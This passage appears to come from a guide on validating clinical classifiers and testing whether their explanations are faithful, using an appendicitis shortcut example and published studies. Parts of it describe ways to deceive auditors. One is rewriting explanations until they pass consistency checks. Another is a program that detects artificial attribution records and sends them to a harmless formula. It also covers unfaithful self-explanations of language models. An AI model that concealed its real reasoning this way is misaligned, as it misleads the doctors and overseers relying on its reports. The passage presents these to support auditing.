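Classifier A gives the child a probability of 0.86, and the child's Alvarado score of 8 is in the high group, so a developer who checked the classifier against the score would find nothing wrong. Suppose the doctor had used both an hour earlier, when the child had the same findings but nobody had called a surgeon yet. The score would still have been 8, but Classifier A's sum would have been −3.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.7, which gives a probability of 0.33.

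The shortcut causes a disagreement before the surgeon's call and hides it afterwards, even though the child's findings haven't changed. If a hospital's records describe children at the end of their visit, most of those with appendicitis will already have a surgeon's call, so a developer who tests only on these records may never see the disagreement. It would help to repeat the check on each child's data as they stood on arrival, after the blood results and after the call.

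### Four causes of disagreement

A conflict between a prediction and the expert model doesn't show which is wrong. Such conflicts have four common causes, each requiring a different check.

| Cause | Example in suspected appendicitis | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The classifier receives a white cell count of 4.5 when the laboratory reported 14.5 | Compare the inputs with the original record |
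| Shortcut | The probability is low because nobody has called a surgeon | Ask who creates the input and when, then change only that input |
| Incomplete expert model | A child on chemotherapy has appendicitis without a raised white cell count | Ask specialists whether the expert model covers such patients |
| Real pattern that experts had missed | An unfamiliar combination of findings predicts appendicitis | Look for it in new patients at other hospitals, taking their treatment into account |

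The classifier and expert knowledge can disagree for two reasons at once. If the system had misread the child's white cell count as 4.5 before the surgeon's call, classifier A would have given a probability of 0.15. Correcting the count raises this to 0.33, which still doesn't fit a score of 8. Then changing only the surgeon's call raises it to 0.86, which shows that the classifier is using the call as a shortcut.

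Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, describe a project with both a probable recording error and a shortcut. The project used the medication doctors had ordered to predict early which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. About half of the patients in the test data (62,776) had no medication on record, yet the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them, so the team suspected that records were missing. When they left out patients with no recorded medication, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

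Keeping those patients but adding the final diagnoses raised it to 0.88. However, doctors decide whether to admit a patient at the time of the final diagnosis, so the model was mostly looking up how often each diagnosis led to admission. About 80% of the patients whose diagnosis was entered as "unspecified" had been admitted, apparently because an earlier policy let doctors omit the diagnosis for admitted patients. The team concluded that the less accurate model without diagnoses was more useful, since it could give an answer early enough to prepare a bed.

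An expert model can be incomplete even if every statement in it is correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) presents a system that combines language models with a solver, a program that checks whether logical rules can all hold at once. The researchers applied it to guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs. Of the conflicts they found, 90.6% arose only in patients with several conditions. The system flags these combinations so that clinicians can set priorities. A classifier that contradicts one guideline for such a patient may be following a pattern that agrees with another.

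The hardest cause of a disagreement to establish is a real pattern that experts had missed. Finding the same pattern at several hospitals is not enough if they all treat the patients concerned the same way. The best-known example concerns pneumonia.

### How asthma appeared to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs as classifier A does.

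The team was also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk published by AAAS, that the team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought said the pattern in the data was probably true.

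Patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows why this was dangerous. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home, and that 95% of them receive intensive care. The records will show a death rate of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, well below the 10.9% for all patients in one of the project's datasets. A hospital that relied on this figure to send patients with asthma home would raise their death rate to 20%. The model would have correctly predicted the risk under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know the risk without intensive care.

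The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew ways to correct it, but decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network could then recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also given asthma a negative weight, but the team could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

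Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalized additive model, which replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

log-odds = starting value + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + …

Caruana and colleagues' model also included ten terms for pairs of inputs. People can inspect every curve. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives in their comparison, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before removing those terms.

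The curves also exposed a problem with the data. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, and the model treated a value of 0 as low risk. The hospitals had apparently entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. An explanation component that reported "low risk because the heart rate is 0" would be faithful and would immediately alert a doctor to the strange coding.

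An explanation component given only the case and the classifier's answer could have hidden the asthma pattern. To justify a low risk, it would probably have mentioned the patient's age or normal temperature, because textbooks don't list asthma as protective against pneumonia.

### Showing the conflict, withholding the prediction or correcting the data

The simplest response is to show the doctor both results. Before anyone calls a surgeon, the screen for the child's case could show the classifier's probability of 0.33 beside the Alvarado score of 8, with a note that the two disagree. If the system also measures how each input affects the classifier's output, it could add that the probability is low mainly because nobody has called a surgeon. The warning would disappear after the call, so the system should store it for the developer.

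Withholding the prediction makes sense if an input is clearly wrong, but it is a poor general response to disagreement. Suppose the classifier and the score agree on 80 of 100 children, and the classifier is right about 72 of those and 10 of the other 20. Its accuracy is 82%. If the system displays only the 80 predictions that match the score, 90% of the displayed predictions are right, although the classifier hasn't improved. The hospital would have to report the 20 withheld predictions along with that figure. A doctor who knows the score also learns little from a prediction that appears only when it agrees with the score.

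If the data are the problem, the developer can correct them and train the classifier again. This is straightforward for a misread blood count, but much harder for asthma. Caruana and colleagues discuss three options for a neural network: training it without patients who have asthma, removing asthma from the inputs, or recording all patients with asthma as having died. The last would make the network predict a high risk for patients with asthma, but it equates receiving care with dying. Collecting data on the real risk without treatment would require leaving some patients untreated, which Caruana points out would be unethical.

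Removing an input also requires care. If a developer just deleted the 2.5 from classifier A, the highest possible sum would be −0.7, and no child could get a probability above 0.33. Caruana and colleagues avoid this by centring each term, so that its average over the training patients is zero. If staff called a surgeon for 40% of the children, the call adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 on average. Centring moves this 1.0 into the starting value, which becomes −2.0. Without the call's term, the child's sum is then −2.0 + 2.3 = 0.3, and the probability is 0.57 both before and after the call. Retraining without the call would be better still, because the three findings might then receive larger weights.

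### Constraining the classifier

A monotonic constraint prevents a prediction from moving in the wrong direction when a chosen input changes and the others stay the same. For a risk that should rise with the stage of a cancer, the condition is:

predicted risk at a higher stage ≥ predicted risk at a lower stage

A developer can impose this during training, for example by rejecting any branch of a decision tree that points the wrong way. The developer can also adjust a finished curve by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For three stages with equal numbers of patients, values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

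Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, tested constraints on 435 patients from a British trial of early bladder cancer. They trained XGBoost to predict whether the cancer would return. They then changed each input to the next worse value for every patient and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. A higher tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of these tests, and carcinoma in situ, another sign of more advanced disease, lowered it in 90.2%.

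Abbas and colleagues then constrained the effects of seven inputs to follow the directions in published risk guidelines. This removed every violation by design, and the AUC hardly changed (0.723 with constraints and 0.718 without). But the constrained model mostly stopped using the inputs whose effects had been in the wrong direction. Out of 18 inputs, tumour stage typically ranked 17th in importance and carcinoma in situ 18th. So the model had not learned how a higher stage increases the risk. Abbas and colleagues consider barely using an input safer than using it with a reversed effect, which is reasonable if another hospital might treat these patients differently.

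*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) also found no loss of accuracy, in a much larger study of survival after treatment for prostate cancer. The researchers asked five clinicians which inputs should always lower the chance of survival, and constrained the model on nine of them, including age and stage. When trained on 68,345 patients, the models with and without constraints both had an AUC of 0.77. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model did better, probably because the clinicians' knowledge made up for the lack of data.

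#### How a model can get around a constraint

Constraining one input may have little effect if another input carries the same information. In *Monotone models*, an online discussion that Garve started, Caruana gives the example of a dataset that accidentally contains the same input twice. Suppose a cancer record lists the stage under two names, and the developer constrains only the first. Training could give the first copy a weight of +0.5 and the second −1.5. A test that raises only the first copy would show the predicted risk rising, as it should, but in a real patient both copies rise together, so the predicted log-odds fall by 1.0 per stage.

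Partly for this reason, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the documentation for a widely available additive model, generally recommends adjusting the curves after training. Several people in the discussion preferred to constrain the model during training so that it can adapt to the constraints. Abbas and colleagues did this, but first removed combined measures that repeated information about the stage or carcinoma in situ.

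For some inputs, the predicted risk shouldn't just rise or fall steadily. Very high and very low temperatures can both be signs of sepsis, so a sepsis model needs a U-shaped curve for temperature. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets doctors edit one part of a curve at a time. In a model trained on 26,564 children, the predicted risk of sepsis dipped at 103–104 °F. A physician who suspected that the dip reflected treatment flattened it, explaining, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." The tool records every edit, and users can reverse edits and see how they affect different groups of patients. One data scientist who tried the tool still worried that people could add any relationship they wanted.

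#### Penalties for irrelevant inputs

Monotonic constraints would not help with classifier A. Its weights for white cells, tenderness and moving pain are already positive, and so is the one for the surgeon's call. The problem is that the call affects the prediction at all. A developer can discourage this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = diagnosis loss + λ × (weight of the surgeon's call)²

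The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.02, a weight of 2.5 adds 0.125 to the loss, while a weight of 0.5 adds only 0.005. Training will therefore shrink the weight even if this makes the fit to the old records slightly worse. In a model with only a few inputs, deleting the call is simpler. Penalties are more useful for images, where a developer can penalise the network for responding to areas outside the organ of interest.

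Someone has to identify the irrelevant input first, and other inputs can replace it. If the records also show whether staff had reserved an operating theatre, the classifier could infer much of the same suspicion from that.

### Rewriting the explanation until it fits

Changing an explanation's text is easier than changing the classifier. If the text fails a consistency check, the system can have a language model rewrite it until it passes. The table shows what each response to a disagreement would do for the child.

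| Response | Probability before the call | Probability after the call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Show the conflict | 0.33, with a warning | 0.86 |
| Withhold conflicting predictions | None | 0.86 |
| Constrain the direction of the three findings | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Remove the call's centred term | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Rewrite the explanation | 0.33, with suitable reasons | 0.86, with suitable reasons |

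Before the call, the rewritten explanation might be "Appendicitis is less likely because there is no rebound tenderness and the child's appetite is normal". An hour later, the screen would list the white cells, the tenderness and the moving pain. Both explanations give medically valid reasons and would pass the vocabulary and direction checks. But classifier A has no input for rebound tenderness or appetite. The three findings on the later screen were already present an hour earlier, and only the call changed the result.

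Redrafting an explanation until it passes the consistency check also filters out the more faithful drafts. Suppose 80% of a language model's drafts mention the surgeon and the check rejects only those drafts. The chance that at least one of ten independent drafts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In most cases the doctor would see a purely medical explanation, even though most drafts had mentioned the shortcut. The system's consistency score would rise even though its predictions hadn't changed.

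Warnings and withheld predictions also leave the classifier unchanged, but they alert the doctor that something is wrong. Rewriting removes that information. A hospital that shows a separate justification should therefore keep a record of the conflict.

Explanations can hide what a model relies on even when nobody rewrites them. Abbas and colleagues used SHAP, a common attribution method, to explain their bladder cancer models. With and without constraints, the usual plots showed a plausible list of the ten most important inputs, and neither list included tumour stage or carcinoma in situ. The attributions for these two inputs mostly had reversed signs in the unconstrained model, but a reader would have had to look beyond the top ten and check the signs to notice.

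Vallon and colleagues tested whether clinicians could notice such differences. Six clinicians saw SHAP plots of the five most important inputs from a constrained and an unconstrained model, for 216 patients in total, and chose the better prediction in each case. The difference was more apparent to them when the two models' attributions for a patient were further apart. The experiment was small, but it suggests that doctors may overlook a reversed pattern that changes the attributions only slightly.

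Someone who wanted to hide the classifier's use of the surgeon's call could also manipulate the attributions. Many attribution methods run the classifier on artificial records, such as a child with a surgeon's call and no symptoms. A program that recognised these records could send them to a harmless formula based on the three findings, while still sending real children's records to classifier A. The attributions would then describe the formula. Comparing the outputs for realistic records, such as the child's before and after the call, could expose the deception.

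### When the classifier may be right

Requiring every prediction to agree with expert knowledge would also prevent a classifier from correcting that knowledge. In the bladder cancer trial, the cancer returned in 45.1% of the patients with the lowest tumour stage, 28.4% of those with the next stage and 18.8% of those with carcinoma in situ. The reversed pattern was therefore real in this group, and the constraints prevented the model from using it.

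Abbas and colleagues think that patients with more advanced disease received stronger treatment, but the trial had no suitable measure of treatment to test this. They also cite research finding that, in patients who receive long-term BCG (a treatment given into the bladder), the number of tumours and previous recurrences predict whether the cancer will return, while stage and grade predict whether it will get worse or cause death. The older risk tables come from patients who did not have long-term BCG, so the directions of effect they give may not hold for current patients.

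However, the unconstrained model wasn't necessarily right about every relationship it reversed. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial, as doctors would expect, yet the model lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of the tests that increased the number of tumours. Being free to contradict the guidelines also didn't improve its AUC. The trial is a good reason to question an expert model, but it doesn't show a classifier discovering something that later research confirmed.

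Expert knowledge can also be too coarse. In the pneumonia study, doctors had divided measurements such as age into ranges they considered meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. In Wang and colleagues' sepsis model, the risk curve for breathing rate was level over a range of moderately fast rates. Their physician kept this level section instead of drawing a tidier straight line through it, because asthma and other lung conditions often cause such rates in children who don't need treatment for sepsis.

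Whether a surprising pattern needs correcting also depends on what the prediction is for. Caruana (2022) considers the original pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which needs to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The same model needs correcting before a doctor uses it to decide on a patient's care.

A hospital that isn't sure whether to trust a surprising pattern can use the constrained classifier for patients and run the unconstrained one in the background. Doctors would not see the unconstrained classifier's predictions, so these could not influence treatment. The developer would record the treatment and outcome of every patient for whom the two classifiers disagreed. If the unconstrained classifier was right more often, including among patients who received similar treatment, specialists would have good reason to review the expert model.

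## Testing whether the explanation reflects the classifier

Suppose the hospital replaces classifier A with a new classifier B, which has nothing to do with the ultrasound classifier of that name. It uses the three clinical findings and has no input for the surgeon's call:

log-odds = −0.5 + 1.0 (raised white cells) + 0.8 (tenderness) + 0.5 (pain moved)

For the child, the sum is again 1.8 and the probability 0.86. An explanation component that is given only the child's findings and the 0.86 gets the same input with either classifier, so it produces the same text for both. The sentence on the child's screen names everything that raised B's result but leaves out the largest influence on A's. It therefore can't be faithful to both classifiers, and would be faithful to B only by chance.

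The component needs information about the classifier, such as the output for the same child without the call, which is 0.33 for A and still 0.86 for B. More medical knowledge wouldn't help, because the facts about appendicitis are the same whichever classifier the hospital uses.

This argument is consistent with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. A and B agree only on some children and disagree about this child without the call, so they reason differently even by this standard. Two programs that agreed on every possible patient would be a harder case, though a doctor using them would never notice the difference.

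### Removing the cited findings, or keeping only those

Two common tests edit the patient's record according to the explanation and run the classifier again. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines a score for each. It calls the first one comprehensiveness, and the removal test uses it:

removal score = probability from the full record − probability without the cited findings

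sufficiency score = probability from the full record − probability from the cited findings alone

A good explanation has a high removal score, because the prediction depends on the cited findings. Its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because those findings alone are enough to produce the prediction.

The table applies both tests to the sentence on the child's screen, treating a removed input as 0.

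| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Without the three cited findings | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Only the three cited findings | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Removal score | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sufficiency score | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The removal test can't distinguish the two classifiers. Without the three findings, A still has the surgeon's call, which brings its sum to −0.5, the same as B's starting value. If the findings are removed one after another, both classifiers' probabilities fall to 0.69, then 0.50, then 0.38. The test shows that the cited findings matter, but not whether something else matters too. The sufficiency test does show this, because it removes the call.

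An explanation of classifier A that cited only the surgeon's call would do little better. Its removal score would be 0.53. Its sufficiency score would be 0.48, because the call alone isn't enough to produce a high probability either. Only an explanation that cites all four inputs gets a sufficiency score of zero.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a simpler version that records only whether the predicted label changes. With a cut-off of 0.5, removing the three findings changes the label for both classifiers, while keeping only those findings changes it for A but not for B. This version is easy to report, but a fall from 0.86 to 0.49 counts the same as a fall to 0.05.

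### Edited patients who could not exist

Both scores depend on how a finding is "removed". For these classifiers, 0 means the finding is absent, which is itself medical information. A developer could instead replace each finding with its average in the hospital's records. With the earlier averages of 60% for raised white cells, 90% for tenderness and 30% for moving pain, both classifiers' outputs would fall only to 0.73, and the removal score would be 0.13 instead of 0.48. A developer should therefore report the replacement values with the score.

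When a classifier has more inputs, editing one of them can produce a patient who could not exist. The child's white cell count is 14.5 × 10^9/L, of which 11.6 are neutrophils. If a test lowers the white cell count to a normal 8 and leaves the neutrophil count unchanged, the record describes a child with more neutrophils than white cells. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a method that changes one feature at a time produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

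The classifier was never trained on such patients, so its output may be a reaction to the strange record and reveal little about how it treats real ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared an ordinary language model with one trained on texts with hidden words. The two were almost equally accurate on film reviews (92.9% and 92.4%), but the same explanation method had a removal score of 52.4 points on the ordinary model and 45.8 on the other. Part of the higher score may come from the ordinary model's reaction to gaps, although the models may also differ in other ways.

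Deleting information can also make different patients look identical. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) makes this point about pairs of sentences that differ only in the deleted words. In a medical record, "white cells raised" and "white cells normal" both become a blank. If the classifier predicts appendicitis from the blank record, the deletion will seem to have no effect for the child with raised white cells and a large effect for the child with normal white cells, even if the white cells mattered equally for both.

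*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes one remedy for text, which is to hide only part of each word's numerical representation, depending on the word's importance score. For patient records, it is usually better to take replacement values from real patients and to change related values together. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) cites research in which up to 36% of the cases edited by some methods were unlike the training data. It adds that a case can resemble the training data and still be implausible, so a doctor should still review a sample of the edited records.

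### Editing an input that the explanation omits

Counterfactual edits can also target inputs that the explanation doesn't cite. If such an edit changes the prediction and the explanation for the edited case doesn't mention the changed input, the explanation has left out something that affected the prediction. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes a version of this test by Atanasova and colleagues for language models, in which a helper program inserts words into a text to change the model's answer.

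Adding a surgeon's call to the child's earlier record raises classifier A's output from 0.33 to 0.86. The new explanation lists the three findings but omits the call, so it fails the test. The same edit leaves classifier B's output at 0.86, so the same explanation passes. Unlike the sufficiency test, this test identifies the missing input, which makes it especially useful for investigating a suspected shortcut.

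Editing a classifier's inputs can reveal only the influence of inputs that someone thought to edit. It can also miss inputs that stand in for each other. Suppose a classifier adds 2.5 to its score if staff have called a surgeon or reserved an operating theatre, and they have done both for a child. Deleting either input alone doesn't change the score, so the developer has to delete both to see their effect.

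Changing several inputs together solves that problem but makes the result harder to interpret. Mayne and colleagues report a case in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 a year, but that a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record did not. Its explanation for the first woman mentioned neither race nor marital status. The explanation therefore left out something that affected the prediction, but one comparison can't show whether it was race, marital status or both.

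An explanation that listed all of ClaMPAPP's 36 or so variables would also always pass, because it would mention every edited input. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that an inserted word may change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other parts of the text. They also note that a program that searches for the inserted word may miss a paraphrase, such as "a specialist has seen the child".

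### Swapping the predicted label

In a label swap, the developer gives the explanation component the child's real findings with a false answer, such as a probability of appendicitis of 0.14 instead of 0.86. If the component then writes "Appendicitis is unlikely because there is no rebound tenderness and the child's appetite is normal", it would have argued for whichever answer it received. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require access to the classifier.

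A component that also receives the classifier's attributions should detect the swap. Classifier A's starting value and four contributions add up to 1.8, which doesn't match a probability of 0.14. The component should report this mismatch rather than generate a made-up reason for it.

But a component that rejects the false answer isn't always faithful. A component with good medical knowledge might reject 0.14 because the child has so many signs of appendicitis, and it would also reject a real 0.14 from a faulty classifier. To separate the two cases, the developer can make the false answer more medically reasonable than the true one. Before the surgeon's call, A's real output is 0.33. A component that relies on medical knowledge would probably accept a false 0.67, while one that checks the attributions would reject it.

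*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related test for language models that explain their own answers. The researchers edit an explanation slightly so that it supports a different answer, then give the model the original question and the edited explanation in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, they count the original explanation as faithful. A model that tends to follow whatever is in its prompt could therefore pass even if its original explanation was unfaithful. The test also can't be applied to classifier A, which can't take an explanation as input.

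### Planting a known shortcut

In most tests of faithfulness, nobody knows what the correct explanation would be, but a developer can make part of it known by planting a shortcut in the training data. The developer adds a meaningless code to the training records of most children with appendicitis and few of the others, then trains a copy of the classifier on the altered data. Next, the developer changes the code in test records to check whether the copy relies on it. If it does, its explanations should mention the code.

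This test can also show where a fault is. If the attributions include the code but the text doesn't, the language model that wrote the text left it out. If the attributions omit it too, the problem is in the attribution method.

Researchers often test a language model's explanations by planting a hint in the question. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, Turpin and colleagues added statements such as "Suggested answer is (A)" and checked whether the explanation mentioned the hint's influence. The results are misleading if they include cases in which the hint had no effect. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, GPT-2, an old and weak model, passed this kind of test in 99% or 100% of cases on three tasks because the added words hardly affected it.

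Suppose a planted code changes the prediction for 20 of 100 children, and the explanation mentions the code for 5 of those 20. The pass rate to report is 25%, measured among the 20 children for whom the code mattered. Across all 100 children it is 85%, because only 15 explanations fail.

Mayne and colleagues note that planted hints influence the newest language models less and less, which leaves few cases to examine. A developer who trains the copy can avoid this by making the code more predictive. But the copy isn't the classifier the hospital uses, and a strange code may be easier to notice than a natural shortcut. A component that reports "code 7" might still omit a call to a surgeon, which looks like ordinary clinical information, so it makes sense to plant several shortcuts, including some that resemble normal entries in a record.

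### Predicting what the classifier will do next

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the classifier's output on related cases. The observer can be a person or another program:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The test needs the related cases because an explanation can give away the answer for the case it describes. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a version in which the observer predicts the output for that same case, so an explanation can do well just by revealing the answer. Suppose observers who see only the children's records guess classifier A's answers correctly 60% of the time. Explanations like "Appendicitis is likely because it is Tuesday" would raise this to 100% for the children who received them, although they give no real reason.

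To prevent this, the developer can tell the observer the classifier's answer for the first child in both conditions and then ask about a different child. For example, the developer could ask about the four imaginary children from the comparison of surrogate rules, who each differ from the first child in one input. An observer who knows only that A predicted appendicitis for the first child might guess appendicitis for all four and be right about three. An observer who also reads "mainly because someone called a surgeon" would be right about all four.

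An observer who read the sentence on the screen as a strict rule would be wrong about all four, as in that comparison. With classifier B, the same observer would be right about only one, because B still predicts appendicitis when any single finding is missing. The sentence names B's inputs correctly but doesn't specify how many of them are needed. A low simulatability score can therefore mean that an explanation is too vague rather than that it names the wrong inputs.

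#### A large test of language models' own explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested simulatability with 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets and explained their answers. Three were medical datasets (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), and the others included income prediction and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

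The researchers collected 7,000 pairs of related questions. In the six datasets of personal records, both cases in a pair came from the data and differed in at most two features, which avoids most impossible patients. Five language models, in a few cases the same ones that had answered the questions, acted as observers. They saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

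Because an observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, or 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points. This normalised gain of 36.5% was the highest in the study. The lowest was 11.0%, so explanations helped on average for every model. Gains varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them.

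Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With an explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%. Almost any sensible explanation might have had some of this effect.

To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This is close to using a separate explanation component that sees only the case and the answer. Average normalised gains were 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, depending on the family, and 28% to 33% for the borrowed ones. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 points and was statistically significant in all five families.

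Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide, and the evidence supports a small advantage. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain was available from another model's explanation, so a positive gain alone is weak evidence that an explanation comes from the model's own reasoning. Language models trained on similar text may decide for many of the same reasons, which would make one model's explanations work unusually well for another. We can't assume that a language model shares as many reasons with a classifier trained on hospital records.

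The study also shows that faithfulness has little to do with correctness. The models rated their confidence in each answer. High-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, and the rare low-confidence answers were right 68% of the time. Yet explanations added 11.9 points to the observers' accuracy for high-confidence answers and only 4.5 for low-confidence ones.

### Why doctors' approval is not evidence of faithfulness

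None of these tests depends on a doctor's approval, because approval measures plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued about human judgement in general. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote or marked as correct. Those reasons show what the model should have done, but an explanation also has to describe the model's mistakes.

One task in *ERASER* is to read reports of clinical trials and decide what effect a treatment had. For one model, an explanation method based on attention (weights inside the network) agreed fairly well with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.51 while random choices scored 0.01. But its removal score was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random words. The method had found the right evidence in the report, but the model's output barely depended on it. This model performed much worse than the best one on the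 task, so a better model might have used the evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject improved user performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text would have played no role in any of the answers.

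A justification component could help doctors catch mistakes even if nobody designed it to. When a diagnosis is wrong, the patient's findings will often offer little support for it, so the component's argument may sound weak. This would give the hospital good reason to keep the component, but it would not show the hospital how the classifier works.

Simulatability tests also use observers, but the observers predict what the model will do instead of rating the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as one way to test an explanation that can't make predictions of its own. They also warn against exempting models that are supposedly interpretable by design, so a concept bottleneck should face the same tests as any other system.

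### The objection that these tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests compare a language model's outputs with each other, such as its answers before and after an edit and the explanation it gives, without examining the internal process that produced the answer. A model could use one internal process to answer and another to explain, and its answers and explanations could still match in every test. Self-consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

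They supported the argument by running eight existing tests and one of their own on 11 language models and five tasks. Some tests, such as one that builds a new input from the explanation, suited only certain tasks. If the tests all measured faithfulness, they should roughly agree. But for one model on one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Each combination of test, model and task used only 100 examples, and results varied considerably between runs, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

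Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the inputs that influenced the answer with the inputs that influenced the explanation. It calculates attributions for both and measures how similar the two lists are, from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the text on the child's screen depends equally on the three findings and not at all on the call:

| Input | Contribution to A's prediction | Contribution to B's prediction | Influence on the text |
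|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon called | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised white cells | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Tenderness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pain moved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Similarity to the text | 0.47 | 0.97 | |

This separates the classifiers without creating a special test patient, although calculating the attributions still involves hiding inputs. It can also miss errors, because a text can depend on the right input and still misreport it. For example, "The white cell count is normal" depends on the white cell count as much as the correct statement does. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency that gets somewhat closer to a model's internal workings.

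#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the test is still useful even if it checks only a necessary condition for faithfulness. If an explanation omits an input that changes the prediction, the developer has found a fault, whatever is happening inside the classifier. The objection applies when an explanation passes, because passing doesn't prove that the explanation reflects how the classifier reached its prediction.

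Another reply is to define faithfulness by behaviour. Mayne and colleagues say that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition covers much of what matters to a hospital, since a doctor needs to know which patients the classifier will misdiagnose. It is less convincing for a system that might behave differently outside the tests, like the program described earlier that detects artificial records and sends them to a harmless formula.

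The objection is also weaker for a separate classifier than for a language model that explains itself. When a developer deletes the surgeon's call and classifier A drops to 0.33, this test measures the classifier directly, and the explanation component has no influence on the result. With a formula as short as A's, the developer can also compare the explanation with the weights. For a large neural network, the internal process remains unknown, and Parcalabescu and Frank's point still holds.

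#### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava created cases in which they knew which explanation was faithful. They altered the facts stored in a language model to produce two versions that gave the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version would answer no because she is stored as a researcher, and the other because she is stored as a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other, just as the sentence about the three findings fits B and not A. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

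No test did this reliably across two language models and four tasks. Choosing at random would be right half the time. The best test rewords the start of a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. CC-SHAP's results for explanations written after the answer ranged from 0.35 to 0.90.

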